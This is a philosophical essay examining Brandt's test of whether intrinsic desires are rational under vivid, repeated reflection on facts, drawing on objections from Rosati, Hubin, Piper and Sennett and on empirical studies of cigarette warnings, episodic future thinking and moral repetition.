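Defenders of full-information theories can also reply that Sobel and Rosati ask for too much precision. Some people choose sensibly between lives they know unequally well. An informed self who remembered the monastery imperfectly would still know far more about it than the actual person knows about the kitchen. This reply seems good if the informed self only gives advice. It is weaker if the informed self's preferences determine what is good for the orphan, because then there is no independent fact about his good that preferences based on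 imperfect memory could approximate.

Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis defending the full-information account against Rosati, argued that a person's ideals should count as part of their motivational system. He was answering her separate objection that the informed self lacks authority, but the idea may also help with the chameleon problem. If the orphan admires patience and honesty, his informed self could keep those ideals while learning about the lives, and use them to compare the lives. However, ten years in a kitchen might change what he admires. If the theory holds his ideals fixed, it prevents some of what he learns from having its normal effect. If it lets them change, the chameleon problem returns.

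Shemmer describes a case in which an informed self undergoes a religious conversion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so an equally rational and well-informed self might not have converted. Full information can therefore leave open what a person ends up wanting, even when no one has to hold two outlooks at once. Shemmer thinks one reading of Railton's theory handles this case and also avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections. On that reading, what it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do limits what the informed self can justifiably want for him. But Shemmer argues that a person's good, understood this way, no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by it.

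### How much of this applies to Brandt

Brandt never asked for full information in Railton's sense. Norlin points out that Rosati argues only against theories that require a person to know everything about the options. He thinks Rosati might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing, and notes that she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is calm and aware of the available information. Brandt's test is much closer to that. The cellist has to reflect on publicly available facts about fame, but she doesn't have to experience every life open to her, and she remains herself while she reflects.

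Baker's omniscient being does not undermine Brandt's view either, since the cellist could not learn everything she will do from any available science. Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over the years, so her informed selves at different ages may disagree about what is good for her. This is awkward for a theory of someone's good over a lifetime. But Brandt was assessing the desires people have at a particular time, and he could accept that the cellist's ambition passes his test when she is twenty-five and fails it when she is fifty.

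The argument about experience does apply to Brandt when getting what someone wants would change them. Suppose several soloists tell the cellist that strangers at dinner upset them for a year or two and then stopped bothering them. Their testimony is relevant, publicly available evidence. She can easily picture the interrupted dinner with her daughter, and she winces, which accurately represents her first year of fame. To picture the fifth year, she would have to imagine the same dinner without minding, which is difficult for someone who minds. She can believe that she would get used to it, but Brandt required more than belief. So she is likely to represent the facts that fit her present outlook more vividly than the facts that don't, which will bias the test somewhat towards the person she already is. Desires for parenthood or a religious life probably raise the same problem more sharply.

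The problem of order applies to Brandt too, even without any exotic experiences, because repeated reflection has to happen in some sequence. Suppose the cellist starts with the soloists' complaints. Her ambition weakens, and when she later thinks about the applause, it seems hollow. If she starts with the applause, she may come to want fame so much that the complaints sound like the grumbling of spoiled people. Her desire might level off at a strength of 3 in the first case and 8 in the second, even though she has gone over the same facts equally often. Brandt's appeal to the asymptote guards against stopping too early, but it doesn't help when the starting point determines which of two asymptotes she approaches.

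Brandt could treat order as he might treat representation, and call a desire irrational only if it would fade whichever accurate representations the person used and in whatever order. The allergic man's longing for the cherry pie would probably meet this standard, since he would lose it whether he began with the test result or with a conversation with someone whose throat had swollen shut. The standard would not settle whether the cellist's ambition is irrational, if its strength really did depend so heavily on where she started. Nor would it settle whether Marta's wish for a smaller nose is.

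## What experiments show about vivid and repeated reminders

Brandt's claim that going over known facts vividly and often can change what a person wants is an empirical one, and he had to rest it mostly on learning theory. How much the presentation of a fact matters to a desire is also an empirical question. Psychologists and health researchers have since run many experiments in which everyone has roughly the same information but some people get it more vividly or more often. They were studying smoking, saving and dieting, so they mostly measured what people did or chose. But Brandt's claim is about what people want for its own sake, which may not change when their behaviour does.

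### Pictures on cigarette packets

The diseased lung on Frank's cigarette packet has never moved him. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of whether such pictures move other smokers. The researchers recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought their cigarettes to weekly appointments for four weeks. For half of them, chosen at random, the researchers stuck one of the existing American text warnings on the side of each packet. For the rest, they covered the top half of the front and back with a warning and a picture of the harm smoking can do. The participants smoked about nine cigarettes a day, so someone who glanced at the label with each cigarette would have seen it around 250 times.

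During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. The picture group felt more fear and disgust and thought about the harm slightly more, but when asked how likely smoking was to harm them, both groups gave an average answer of 3.4 out of 5. This resembles the difference between Leo and Frank, who agree about the odds. The same team later concluded that the pictures work because they are upsetting and memorable, according to UNC's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior*.

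It is less clear that the pictures changed anyone's desire to smoke. At the end of the trial, the two groups had equally positive attitudes to the rewards of smoking, 3.0 out of 5. This does not support the hypothesis, which Brewer and colleagues had considered, that ugly pictures "tarnish" smoking by making it less enjoyable. Those ratings are the trial's closest measure of intrinsic desire. A smoker may try to quit because the packet keeps reminding her that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. The reminders make her instrumental reason to stop more vivid, but she may like cigarettes as much as ever.

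The trial didn't hold the information completely fixed either. The picture labels were larger, more prominent and differently worded, so we can't tell how much of the six-point difference came from the pictures. People with picture labels also had more conversations about the warnings, 1.8 a week compared with 1.2. If a smoker's husband saw the packet and called the habit disgusting, she may have quit because of his evaluative language, which Brandt excluded from cognitive psychotherapy.

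*Effects of Pictorial Warning Labels for Cigarettes and Quit-Efficacy on Emotional Responses* describes a smaller trial whose measures included satisfaction with smoking. For 28 days, 244 daily smokers received their usual brand with a text warning, a picture and text, or a picture with extra text about the risks. The pictures provoked stronger emotions than text alone did, and stronger emotions predicted less satisfaction from smoking. Brandt would have expected this, but it is weak evidence for his view because the researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not the emotions. Perhaps the pictures most upset people who were already starting to enjoy smoking less.

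Other studies also favour pictures. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), Brewer's group found pictures more effective than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, though only one of the pooled experiments had looked at smoking behaviour. *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (2025) reports a 21-day trial with 1,029 people, a third of whom saw no warning. About 40% of those shown graphic warnings tried to quit, compared with about 30% in both the text-only group and the group without warnings. Repeatedly seeing a plain sentence apparently had almost no effect. This looks like the case Brandt needs, in which dull reminders have a k close to zero in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But the graphic warnings might also have told some people things they didn't know.

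### Imagining the future

Experiments on patience come closer to giving everyone the same information. In a typical one, everyone is offered the same choices, such as five euros now or ten euros in two months. Before choosing, some people imagine in detail an event that might happen to them, such as a weekend at the seaside, while the rest do some other task. Psychologists call this imagining episodic future thinking.

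Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2021), in *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles on choices about money and health. Imagining the future shifted choices towards the more farsighted option by 0.44 standard deviations, so the average person who imagined a future event was more patient than roughly two thirds of those who didn't. The effect was larger when people imagined the events more vividly. Cheng, Bi and Wu (2023), in *The Effect of Episodic Future Thinking on Intertemporal Monetary Choice*, pooled 46 papers with 8,397 participants, presumably including many of the same experiments, and found an effect of 0.5 standard deviations that also depended on vividness.

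In 1963 Brandt predicted that someone with the facts vividly in mind would no longer prefer one good to another just because it came sooner. People in these experiments did become more patient, but only somewhat. He could reply that none of them reached ideal vividness.

How the imagining works is a harder question for Brandt, because in some of the studies people could imagine any event they liked. Someone who pictures her sister's wedding and then waits for the ten euros hasn't considered any fact about the ten euros, so Brandt would have to treat the thought as irrelevant. The effect was stronger when the imagined event involved the delayed reward, although Rösch and colleagues note that the few experiments directly comparing related and unrelated events were inconclusive. The effect was also stronger for pleasant events. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which imagining unpleasant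 events made people less patient, though another experiment found the opposite. But someone can picture a funeral in March as vividly and accurately as a holiday, and there is no good reason for either event to determine how much ten euros that month is worth.

Vivid imagining may also change what people believe. Rösch and colleagues mention evidence that people judge an event more likely after imagining it vividly, which could make them more patient by making the future seem more certain. If so, imagining changes the information people act on. An inflated estimate wouldn't serve Brandt's purpose, which was to give accurate beliefs their full effect.

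Detailed imagining is also not enough by itself. *Putting prospection into practice*, a review of methods, describes experiments in which people who imagined future events became more patient than people who imagined present events or recalled past ones. In one of them, with 94 female undergraduates, those who imagined future events involving food also ate fewer calories than those who recalled past ones. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people recalled detailed memories. This reduced impatience on one measure but not another in the first experiment, and didn't reduce it in the third.

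Money is a poor stand-in for the things Brandt cared about, since hardly anyone wants ten euros for its own sake. Years of life are a better one, but *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports that imagining the future did not significantly change how people weighed nearer years against later ones. The evidence on food is more encouraging. *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of people with higher weight and concludes that imagining the future improves both kinds of choice. However, a person who chooses salad after picturing a summer hike may still want cake as much as before, so a change in choice doesn't show that the desire changed.

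### Training people to picture their goals

Andrade and May think that picturing a craved thing strengthens the craving. With several colleagues, they have tried teaching people to picture their goals instead. Solbrig, Whalley and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Imagery Training versus Motivational Interviewing for Weight Loss*, compared this training with motivational interviewing, an established style of counselling in which people talk through their own reasons for changing. They randomly assigned 120 overweight adults to one or the other. Everyone had the same number of sessions, totalling less than four hours over six months, and nobody got advice on diet or exercise.

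The imagery group pictured, as vividly as they could, what it would be like to reach their goals and what they would do in the coming days. They chose a routine activity as a cue to practise this imagery. The therapist avoided language that might prompt images with the other group, and offered them a sheet for writing down their reasons and plans to reread at home. After six months the imagery group had lost 4.1 kg on average and the other group 0.7 kg. Six months later, with no further help, the losses were 6.4 kg and 0.7 kg.

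That is a very large difference between two treatments with much the same content, and it is probably larger than the true effect. The researchers had wanted 191 participants and accept that such a small trial may have overestimated the effect. Solbrig delivered both treatments herself, and a therapist may be more persuasive when giving the treatment she has high hopes for, although an outside rater scored her counselling skills about equally in both.

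This trial comes closer to Brandt's procedure than the others, because people went over their own reasons vividly, repeatedly and at chosen moments. But they mainly pictured success, and nobody asked them to dwell with equal care on the food they would be giving up, so they weren't reflecting on all the relevant facts. All of them had also volunteered to lose weight, and the training may have strengthened that desire without weakening their appetite. In one exercise, the "Cravings Buster", people switched from picturing the food to picturing the goal, which can help someone resist a craving without giving her any reason to think it mistaken.

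In *Imaginal retraining decreases craving for high-calorie food in overweight and obese women*, Moritz, Göritz and colleagues (2019) assigned 384 women either to a waiting list or to a manual for retraining their response to tempting food in imagination. They report that the retraining reduced craving. But the method drills a response and doesn't present facts about food, so it is closer to weakening a desire for a martini by reciting multiplication tables than to Brandt's reflection. If imagination can weaken a craving without any facts, a study that combines the two has to show that the facts contributed to the effect.

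### What repetition does to a feeling

Some of the best evidence on repetition comes from research on moral judgement. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent news headlines to the phones of 607 Americans for 15 days. The headlines under study were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. By the end of a survey on day 16, each person had seen some of these headlines once and others two, four, eight or 16 times.

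People rated the repeated wrongs as slightly less unethical than the new ones, 79.4 compared with 80.9 out of 100. They were also less angry about them, which seemed to account for much of the difference. Yet they found the repeated stories more believable, 51.1 compared with 47.3. These effects are small, but together they are awkward for Brandt. He wanted a person to hold a fact in mind without any doubt and to feel its full force, and repetition seems to reduce both the doubt and the force.

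Repetition apparently makes people more lenient by dulling their feelings. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found the same leniency across seven experiments with 3,301 people, and it disappeared when he told participants to base their judgements on reason and not emotion. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, point out that hearing about a wrong from many sources can also make people condemn it more, because it suggests that the wrong is notorious. When they told participants that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition no longer made it seem less wrong, though people's feelings still faded. Brandt can't use this remedy, because other people's outrage is the sort of influence he excluded.

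He could fairly reply that glancing at a headline isn't reflection, and that someone who pictured the animals afresh each time might stay just as angry. A study of 12,600 people in ten European countries, summarised by the North American Quitline Consortium, distinguishes getting used to a particular warning picture from getting used to warning pictures in general. New pictures would help only with the first, and the headline research gives some reason to expect the second. In an experiment in Brady and Effron's online supplement, 1,003 people saw headlines about the same wrong from different news outlets, and still rated the repeated wrongs 1.9 points less unethical than new ones.

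Fading feelings don't always undo a change in behaviour. In the cigarette-packet trial, smokers' unpleasant reactions to the pictures weakened over the four weeks, but their intentions to quit strengthened and they skipped more and more cigarettes. If repetition wears out the vividness itself, however, it can distort Brandt's verdict. The cellist's desire for fame fell from 10 towards 6 because each reflection closed half the remaining gap. Suppose instead that each later reflection has only half the power of the one before, so that the second closes a quarter of the remaining gap, the third an eighth, and so on. In general,

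Vₙ = λ + (V₀ − λ)(1 − k)(1 − kd)(1 − kd²)…(1 − kdⁿ⁻¹)

where d is the fraction of its power that a reflection keeps from one occasion to the next. With k and d both at 0.5, her desire changes like this:

| Reflections | Equally vivid each time | Fading vividness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 7.2 |
| Limit | 6 | 7.2 |

In the right-hand column, her desire levels off well above 6. Following Brandt's advice, she would conclude that more reflection would not change it further, but it levelled off because her thoughts had become less vivid. So keeping the thoughts vivid matters to the verdict on her desire, even if vividness affects only the speed of learning.

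The first, strongest reaction to a fact is not necessarily the right one. A medical student may faint at her first dissection and feel calm at her tenth, and few people would say that she understood the body better when she fainted. Some of the force of a first reaction comes from surprise, which Brandt should be glad to lose. He therefore needs to tell whether a feeling has faded because the person has stopped taking in the fact or because the feeling was exaggerated, and he can't do this from the decline alone.

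The shape of the curve may also be a problem for Brandt's test. Pillai and colleagues found that unethicality ratings fell with the logarithm of the number of views, by about half a point for each doubling. A logarithmic curve flattens but has no asymptote, so ratings would never settle at a final level that Brandt could call the verdict. This hardly matters in practice for effects of that size, since lowering a rating by ten points at the same rate would take more than a quarter of a million views.

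### Testing the desire itself

A direct experiment on Brandt's test would need an intrinsic desire whose consequences researchers can remove. The desire to play slot machines might be suitable. Suppose some people play because they enjoy it, on machines that keep 10p of every pound staked. Researchers could offer them a free machine with no prizes, on which they can't lose money, and measure how much dull work they would do for another ten minutes of play. They could measure this again after the players had repeatedly and vividly reflected on their usual losses. If reflection only made a player more careful with her money, she should work as hard for the free play as she did before. If she does less work for it, her liking for the game itself has probably weakened.

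All participants would learn the same facts, and the researchers would check at the start and the end that the groups held the same beliefs about the odds. They would randomly assign people to go over the facts either plainly or vividly, and once, ten times or forty times, at moments when they felt like playing. The facts would have to include pleasant ones, such as the lights and the company, and their order and form would vary from person to person. Another group would reflect just as vividly on a gambling machine that actually keeps only a penny of each pound staked. If this group lost the desire to play just as fast, the amount people lose would explain little of the change.

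At every session the researchers would also look for signs, other than a change in the wish to play, that the person was still taking in the facts, such as starting to work out what an evening's play costs. This would help them tell whether the desire had stopped changing because the facts had taken full effect or because the person was no longer taking them in. They would test everyone again some months later, including in an arcade, because extinguished responses often return.

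Brandt's test applies to one person at a time, so group averages still wouldn't show whose desires pass it. If the desire fell by a fifth on average, everyone might have lost a fifth of it, or one person in five might have lost all of it. The researchers would need to measure each person's desire many times to track how it changed, and the measurements themselves could change it. In Brewer's trial, positive attitudes to smoking fell from 3.3 to 3.0 in both groups, perhaps partly because the surveys made everyone think about their smoking.

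If most of the players worked as hard for the free machine after forty vivid sessions as they had before, Brandt would have to call their desire to play slot machines rational, however much they had lost by playing.

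## Which desires fail the test and which pass

Brandt had no such experiment to rely on when he said which desires he expected to fail. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he described four kinds of intrinsic desire that he thought were mistaken. Some rest on false beliefs. Others are artificial, instilled by a culture in people with little experience of the thing desired. A third kind comes from generalising from untypical cases, and a fourth is too strong because the person went without something as a child.

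One of Brandt's examples is a professor who is appalled at the thought of leaving Harvard. His horror could have come about in any of these ways, and the facts that would weaken it depend on how it did. Suppose a good university in Iowa has offered him a job with higher pay and more time to write.

### Four kinds of mistake

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper illustrates a desire based on false belief with someone who wants to be a stockbroker because she thinks her parents want her to be financially secure for life. Learning that they care more about her happiness, and don't think it takes that much money, may be enough to end the desire.

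But she wants the job only as a means to pleasing her parents, and Brandt did not set out to criticise desires of that sort. Stuart Rosenbaum, whom Sennett cites, even says that instrumental desires "are simply beliefs" about how to satisfy some other desire. On that view, once she has corrected the belief, there is nothing left to criticise.

For Brandt's purposes, the false belief must have left behind an intrinsic desire or aversion. Perhaps the professor's supervisor told him at twenty-three that nobody does serious work outside Harvard and two or three other places. He believed it for years and came to feel that working anywhere else was faintly shameful. He no longer believes it, and could name a dozen people elsewhere whose work he envies, but he still feels the shame. To weaken it, he could go through the papers he most admires and picture the place where each was written, ideally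 with the letter from Iowa in his hand.

"Mistaken" is a better word than "irrational" for an aversion like this. Parfit (2001) imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. He says it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to. Similarly, a young man who trusted a distinguished supervisor may have been rational, in the ordinary sense, to want to avoid Iowa.

When a culture instils a desire artificially, there may be no false belief to correct. Piper describes these desires and aversions as coming from advertising or cultural bias, not from experience. Her example is someone who dislikes a low-prestige occupation that may be quite satisfying in practice. Perhaps the professor grew up in a family that was embarrassed when a cousin took a post at a state college. Nobody told him anything false about Iowa. An accurate picture of an ordinary day there might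 help him, including the seminar, the students who have done the reading and the short walk home.

The word "artificially" matters here because people learn much of what they care about from others. Most children learn to hate cruelty from stories and scoldings before they have seen much of it, and Brandt presumably didn't want to call that hatred a mistake. A natural test is whether experience of the thing would have produced the same response. A child who saw someone beating a dog would probably hate it without any scolding, but someone who taught in Iowa for a year might find nothing shameful about teaching there.

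Piper illustrates generalising from untypical cases with a person who was once bitten by a dog and now assumes that all dogs are apt to bite. The relevant facts are about the dogs that didn't bite her. If she has passed five dogs a week for thirty years, there have been 7,800 of them, although she crossed the road to avoid most of them and so learned little. Some dogs do bite, so reflection shouldn't remove her fear, but it should narrow it to dogs that growl or strain at the lead. Brandt allowed a desire to be partly irrational, so he can criticise her fear of dogs in general without criticising her fear of threatening ones. The professor might have made the same kind of mistake if he once spent a miserable term at another university, when it rained and his wife was ill.

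Desires that come from early deprivation are different, because almost everyone wants these things to some degree and the mistake is wanting them too much. Piper mentions people who accumulate power because they were powerless as children, or wealth because they were poor, or who seek recognition because they were neglected. If the professor got little attention as a boy, he may love the moment at parties when strangers hear where he works and turn towards him. He should dwell on how soon they turn away, and on how little he has enjoyed the rest of those parties.

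Piper doubts that desires like these would fade, partly because a rich man may enjoy recalling his childhood poverty. She adds that such a desire may be so deeply embedded in someone's character that nothing would remove it. She thinks Brandt needed something like Aristotle's requirement that a person know both the universal and the particular. For example, a man might agree that no salary makes up for a poor childhood but never notice that this applies to him when he haggles over this year's bonus.

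Learning theory partly supports her doubt, because extinction requires the old outcome to stop occurring. Most dogs don't bite, and Iowa would probably turn out not to be shameful, but strangers do turn round when the professor says "Harvard". He gets what he wants each time, so there is less reason to expect his desire to fade.

The four kinds overlap. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper describes an adult who indulges an overwhelming craving for condensed milk to the exclusion of friendship, because as an infant he associated the milk with being nurtured. One could call this a generalisation from an untypical case or, if he got little other comfort, the effect of deprivation. Either way, the relevant fact is that friends could give him what he is looking for in the milk.

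All four kinds are defined by how a desire arose, but whether a desire passes Brandt's test depends on how reflection would affect it now. He thought that desires with these histories would usually weaken when people reflected on the facts. But a desire with a bad history might survive reflection, and a desire might fade even if nothing was wrong with its history.

### Carols and mothers

Brandt saw that his learning theory might count too many desires as irrational. Suppose a girl comes to love carols because she hears them in a warm room, with presents under the tree and her parents in a good mood. At forty she hardly gets presents any more. According to the theory of extinction, her love of carols could weaken if she kept reminding herself that carols and presents are different things. Her affection for her mother could weaken in the same way, since it may have begun with milk and warmth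 that she has long been able to get elsewhere.

Brandt's list of vulnerable desires, which Piper quotes, extends to "desire even for one's own happiness". Piper explains that the list has no natural end because a person can always find some difference to dwell on. Every desire differs in some details from others of its general class, and everyone's conditioning was idiosyncratic in some way.

Brandt replied that only what reflection would actually diminish counts as irrational, and Piper objected that this is still hypothetical. She makes a better point just afterwards, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. If Brandt had written that a desire is irrational to the extent that reflection *will* diminish it, his claim would not have been hypothetical, but he would have had to wait and see what happened to every desire. She thinks he can't wait, because he needs to claim in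 advance that benevolent desires are rational. He also needs evidence if he keeps the word "would". He can't rely on the theory of extinction alone to say today that the professor's horror would fade and the love of carols wouldn't, because the theory implies that both could.

He can do better by looking at what has happened since the person learned the response. The woman sings carols every December with people she is fond of, and she probably likes the tunes as well. Her mother rings on Sundays and makes her laugh. These facts are also relevant, so she has to reflect on them as well as the facts about presents and milk. The professor has never spent a day in Iowa, so nothing there has confirmed his horror. Learning theory does then predict a difference. Likings should mostly hold if their objects keep giving pleasure, while aversions should mostly fade if they have lasted only because the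 person kept away.

However, this makes the professor's love of recognition seem to pass the test, although Brandt would have called it mistaken if it came from a neglected childhood. It also has an unwelcome result for some kinds of love. Suppose the woman's mother now has dementia, doesn't recognise her and is often unkind. Brandt could call the woman's affection rational if it survived the test, but if thirty evenings of reflecting vividly on her mother's present state halved it, he would have to call it partly irrational. Few people would agree that she had been making a mistake.

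### Losing a desire for the wrong reason

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, argues that a desire might fail Brandt's test even if nothing is wrong with it. A man who wants tripe for dinner might stop wanting it if he repeatedly and vividly pictured the cow's stomach it comes from. A woman who wants to spend her life with someone might stop wanting to if she knew every thought that person had ever had. Hubin attributes these changes to squeamishness or insecurity. He says we may hope that reflection would remove the squeamishness or insecurity rather than the desire, but he sees no reason to expect this.

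As it stands, the partner example doesn't count against Brandt, because his test includes only available information and nobody can find out every thought another person has ever had. It would count against him if the information came from a candid diary instead.

Hubin also imagines that vivid awareness of the facts might alter someone's brain in a way that caused bizarre, unrelated desires or destroyed the capacity to desire at all. He thinks Brandt could exclude this only with qualifications that look ad hoc. But Brandt already excludes it with the condition that rules out reciting multiplication tables to get rid of a desire for a martini.

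The tripe is a harder case, because the man's disgust does come from thinking about what tripe is. Brandt's best answer is to appeal to repetition. Thinking about a cow's stomach once may put the man off tripe, but butchers handle such things every working day and some of them presumably still like it. If his disgust wears off with repeated reflection and his appetite returns, his desire for tripe passes the test and his disgust fails it. For some people the disgust won't wear off. Brandt would have to call their taste for tripe irrational, and Hubin seems right that this would be a mistake.

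One-sided reflection can also make a desire appear to fail. Hubin says that the desire to have children would be irrational if it didn't survive repeated thoughts of dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, though he adds that there may be something to say on the other side. Brandt's definition requires people to consider the pleasures of having children too, since these are also relevant facts. A couple who try the procedure when tired may give those pleasures too little weight.

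Hubin concludes that it matters whether a desire *should* fade under reflection, not whether it would. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper sets out a reading of the test that would allow for this "should". She compares Brandt's test with John Stuart Mill's test for higher pleasures, which relies on the choices of people with enough education and experience to judge. Their choosing a pleasure could be what makes it higher or, as Piper thinks Mill held, they could choose it because they can recognise that it is higher.

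If Brandt had followed Mill, a desire would survive reflection because the person recognised that its content was rational. Piper gives the example of a desire for friendly social relations, which might be obviously rational even though other emotions blind someone to its rationality. If such a person lost the desire, that wouldn't count against it. Similarly, the man's loss of appetite needn't count against his taste for tripe. But as Piper says, Brandt would have had to explain what makes the content of a desire rational and how people recognise it. He would then have given up the hope of criticising desires using only facts and logic.

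### Cravings that reflection doesn't reach

Brandt warned that his definition might surprise readers, because it counts a desire as rational if a person learned it too early and too firmly for reflection to remove it.

Sennett thinks this should have troubled Brandt much more than it did. He describes a man who eats compulsively even though he is fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even when he loses his family, job and friends. If reflection doesn't weaken these men's desires, the desires are rational in Brandt's sense, but Sennett says the two cases seem to be paradigms of irrational behaviour.

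Brandt had a separate account of rational action. As Hubin explains it, an action is fully rational if the person would perform it with their beliefs in the best possible order and all their desires rational. Suppose that the alcoholic, when fully informed, wants a drink with a strength of 7 and his family back with a strength of 10, and knows he can't have both. The fully rational thing is to stay sober, so his drinking is irrational even though his craving passes the test. Brandt needn't criticise another man who craves a drink for the rest of his life but never takes one.

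If the strengths were reversed, Brandt would probably have to say that drinking was fully rational. A defender could point out that many such cravings aren't intrinsic. If a man drinks only to stop feeling wretched, reflecting on the fact that he will feel worse by morning might well change what he wants. But this reply wouldn't help with someone who simply loves being drunk.

Noah Lemos, whom Sennett quotes, thought that cognitive psychotherapy might not remove all intense cravings, even if it removed some. He also couldn't see why being free of them should matter to whether a person acts rationally. The man who craves a drink and never takes one supports this second doubt, since he may act as sensibly as anyone. Lemos also thought that Brandt's definitions count some desires as irrational that people naturally consider rational, and vice versa. This complaint is weaker against a reforming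 definition, which can still be useful if it changes some ordinary verdicts, but not too many.

Sennett's most extreme case is a person so withdrawn in psychosis that confronting her with facts has no effect. All her desires would then count as rational. He expects Brandt to reply that the theory is about people who function normally, and answers that they may differ from her only in degree. Anyone who has fought a deeply ingrained habit, he says, knows how little effect the facts can have.

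Brandt's better reply is that someone who can't take in the facts hasn't reflected on them, so her desires haven't been tested. But this reply doesn't cover the compulsive eater, who may have thought about his heart for years and made his will. He has plainly taken in the risk, and he still wants the second cake.

Strange desires, like destructive ones, may pass the test. Hubin discusses a woman he calls Scarlet, who wants to keep a saucer of mud with her always, for no further reason. She might lose the desire if she thought about the inconvenience, but if she didn't, Brandt would have to call it rational.

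Hubin also discusses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a minor pain next Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. His indifference may well fail the test, as most people would expect. If he pictured both pains equally vividly, he would find nothing in the agony itself that marked it as happening on a Tuesday, and Brandt argued in 1963 that a date has no quality that could attract anyone.

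That is only a prediction, however. If the man reflected for a year and still didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, Brandt would have no further criticism. Parfit would still call him irrational for preferring the worse of two pains for no reason. Hubin replies that nobody can give a reason for a desire that rests on no other desire, and that the ordinary desire to avoid pain is one of these.

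Norman Daniels wanted to use stronger methods on clearly mistaken desires, but he needed a way to identify them other than cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt's four kinds of mistake might provide one. If the professor's horror came from one wet term with a sick wife, he generalised from an untypical case, whether or not reflection can change how he feels. A hypnotist would therefore be correcting a mistake by removing his horror, but probably not by removing his love of his subject.

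On this proposal, though, a desire's history would determine whether it was mistaken, and surviving reflection would show only how hard it was to change. Brandt didn't go that far even in 1998, when he still counted a preference as mistaken only if reflecting on the defects in its history would change it.

A desire's history can't be the whole standard either. Suppose Piper's stockbroker takes the job to please her parents, learns ten years later that they never minded, and finds that she now loves the work for its own sake. Her desire began with a false belief, but she has since had plenty of experience of the work. A fairer rule would call a desire mistaken if it arose in one of Brandt's four ways and nothing in the person's later experience has supported it. The professor's horror would then be mistaken even if he never lost it. The alcoholic's craving might not be, since he may have started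 to like drink because he correctly learned how pleasant it was. So this rule wouldn't always give the verdict Sennett wants.

### Neither rational nor irrational

Sennett's proposal of a third class, for desires that reflection would neither weaken nor strengthen, changes the verdict on many of these cases.

| What reflection would do to the desire | Brandt's verdict | Verdict with a third class |
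|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Irrational | Irrational |
| Weaken it | Partly irrational | Irrational, at least in part |
| Leave it unchanged | Rational | Neither |
| Strengthen or create it | Rational | Rational |

With a third class, Brandt could keep the word "rational" for desires that the facts help to support. The compulsive eater's desire would no longer count as rational, and neither would Scarlet's desire for her saucer of mud. This seems an improvement. Piper complains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt's conception of rational desire "fails to identify any desire at all as clearly rational". A desire may survive reflection just because the person is stuck with it.

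But Sennett wanted to say that there is something irrational about the alcoholic, and the third class only stops Brandt from calling the alcoholic's craving rational. It also puts the craving in the same class as a liking for vanilla. The two seem very different, because many facts could count against drinking but hardly any could count against liking vanilla. To separate them, Brandt would have to say that the facts ought to have weakened the craving. His definition gives him no way to say this, because the "ought" is the same as Hubin's "should".

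The third class also depends awkwardly on how much a person has already reflected. Suppose two fathers want to spend time with their daughters. One has often thought vividly about how much he enjoys his daughter's company, and the other has been too busy. If both now reflect, the busy father's desire grows, so it is rational. The thoughtful father's desire stays the same, because the facts have already had their effect on him, so it is neither rational nor irrational. To avoid this plainly wrong result, Sennett would have to compare the thoughtful father's desire with what it would have been if he had never taken in those facts.

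Shope had noticed the choice behind this dispute. He wrote that rational desires may be those that manifest rationality, or those "which at least do not conflict with its manifestations". A liking for vanilla meets the second, weaker condition but probably not the first. Brandt chose the weaker condition, and Sennett's third class contains the desires that meet only that condition. Shope thought that nobody could yet say what the manifestations of rationality are.

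Brandt could accept the third class and still cover vanilla ice cream by replacing "good" with "desired, and not irrationally". But this phrase would also cover the alcoholic's whisky if his craving survived reflection. If Brandt instead required the facts to strengthen or create the desire, he would exclude both the whisky and the ice cream.

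## Why it should matter that a desire would survive

Owen collects fountain pens. He has about two hundred, and his interest goes back to a boy at school who wouldn't let him touch a beautiful one. Suppose a psychologist could show that Owen would stop wanting pens if he went over the facts about them vividly, often enough and at the right moments. Owen has never done this and doesn't plan to. His desire is irrational in Brandt's sense, but he may accept that and still ask why he should care.

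### Brandt's defence

Brandt devoted a chapter of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* to this question. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* attributes three reasons to him. The first is that people satisfy more of their desires when they act on full information. The second is that irrational desires interfere with other desires, as when someone longs for a holiday in the Bahamas but has an irrational aversion to going outside. The third is that people dislike finding that their desires don't fit their beliefs.

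A rational action here means one free of cognitive defects at the moment of decision. In discussing information, Brandt argued that such an action comes from a procedure suited to satisfying the agent's desires, whatever they are. Since every agent has desires, showing someone that an action is rational recommends it to her "of necessity".

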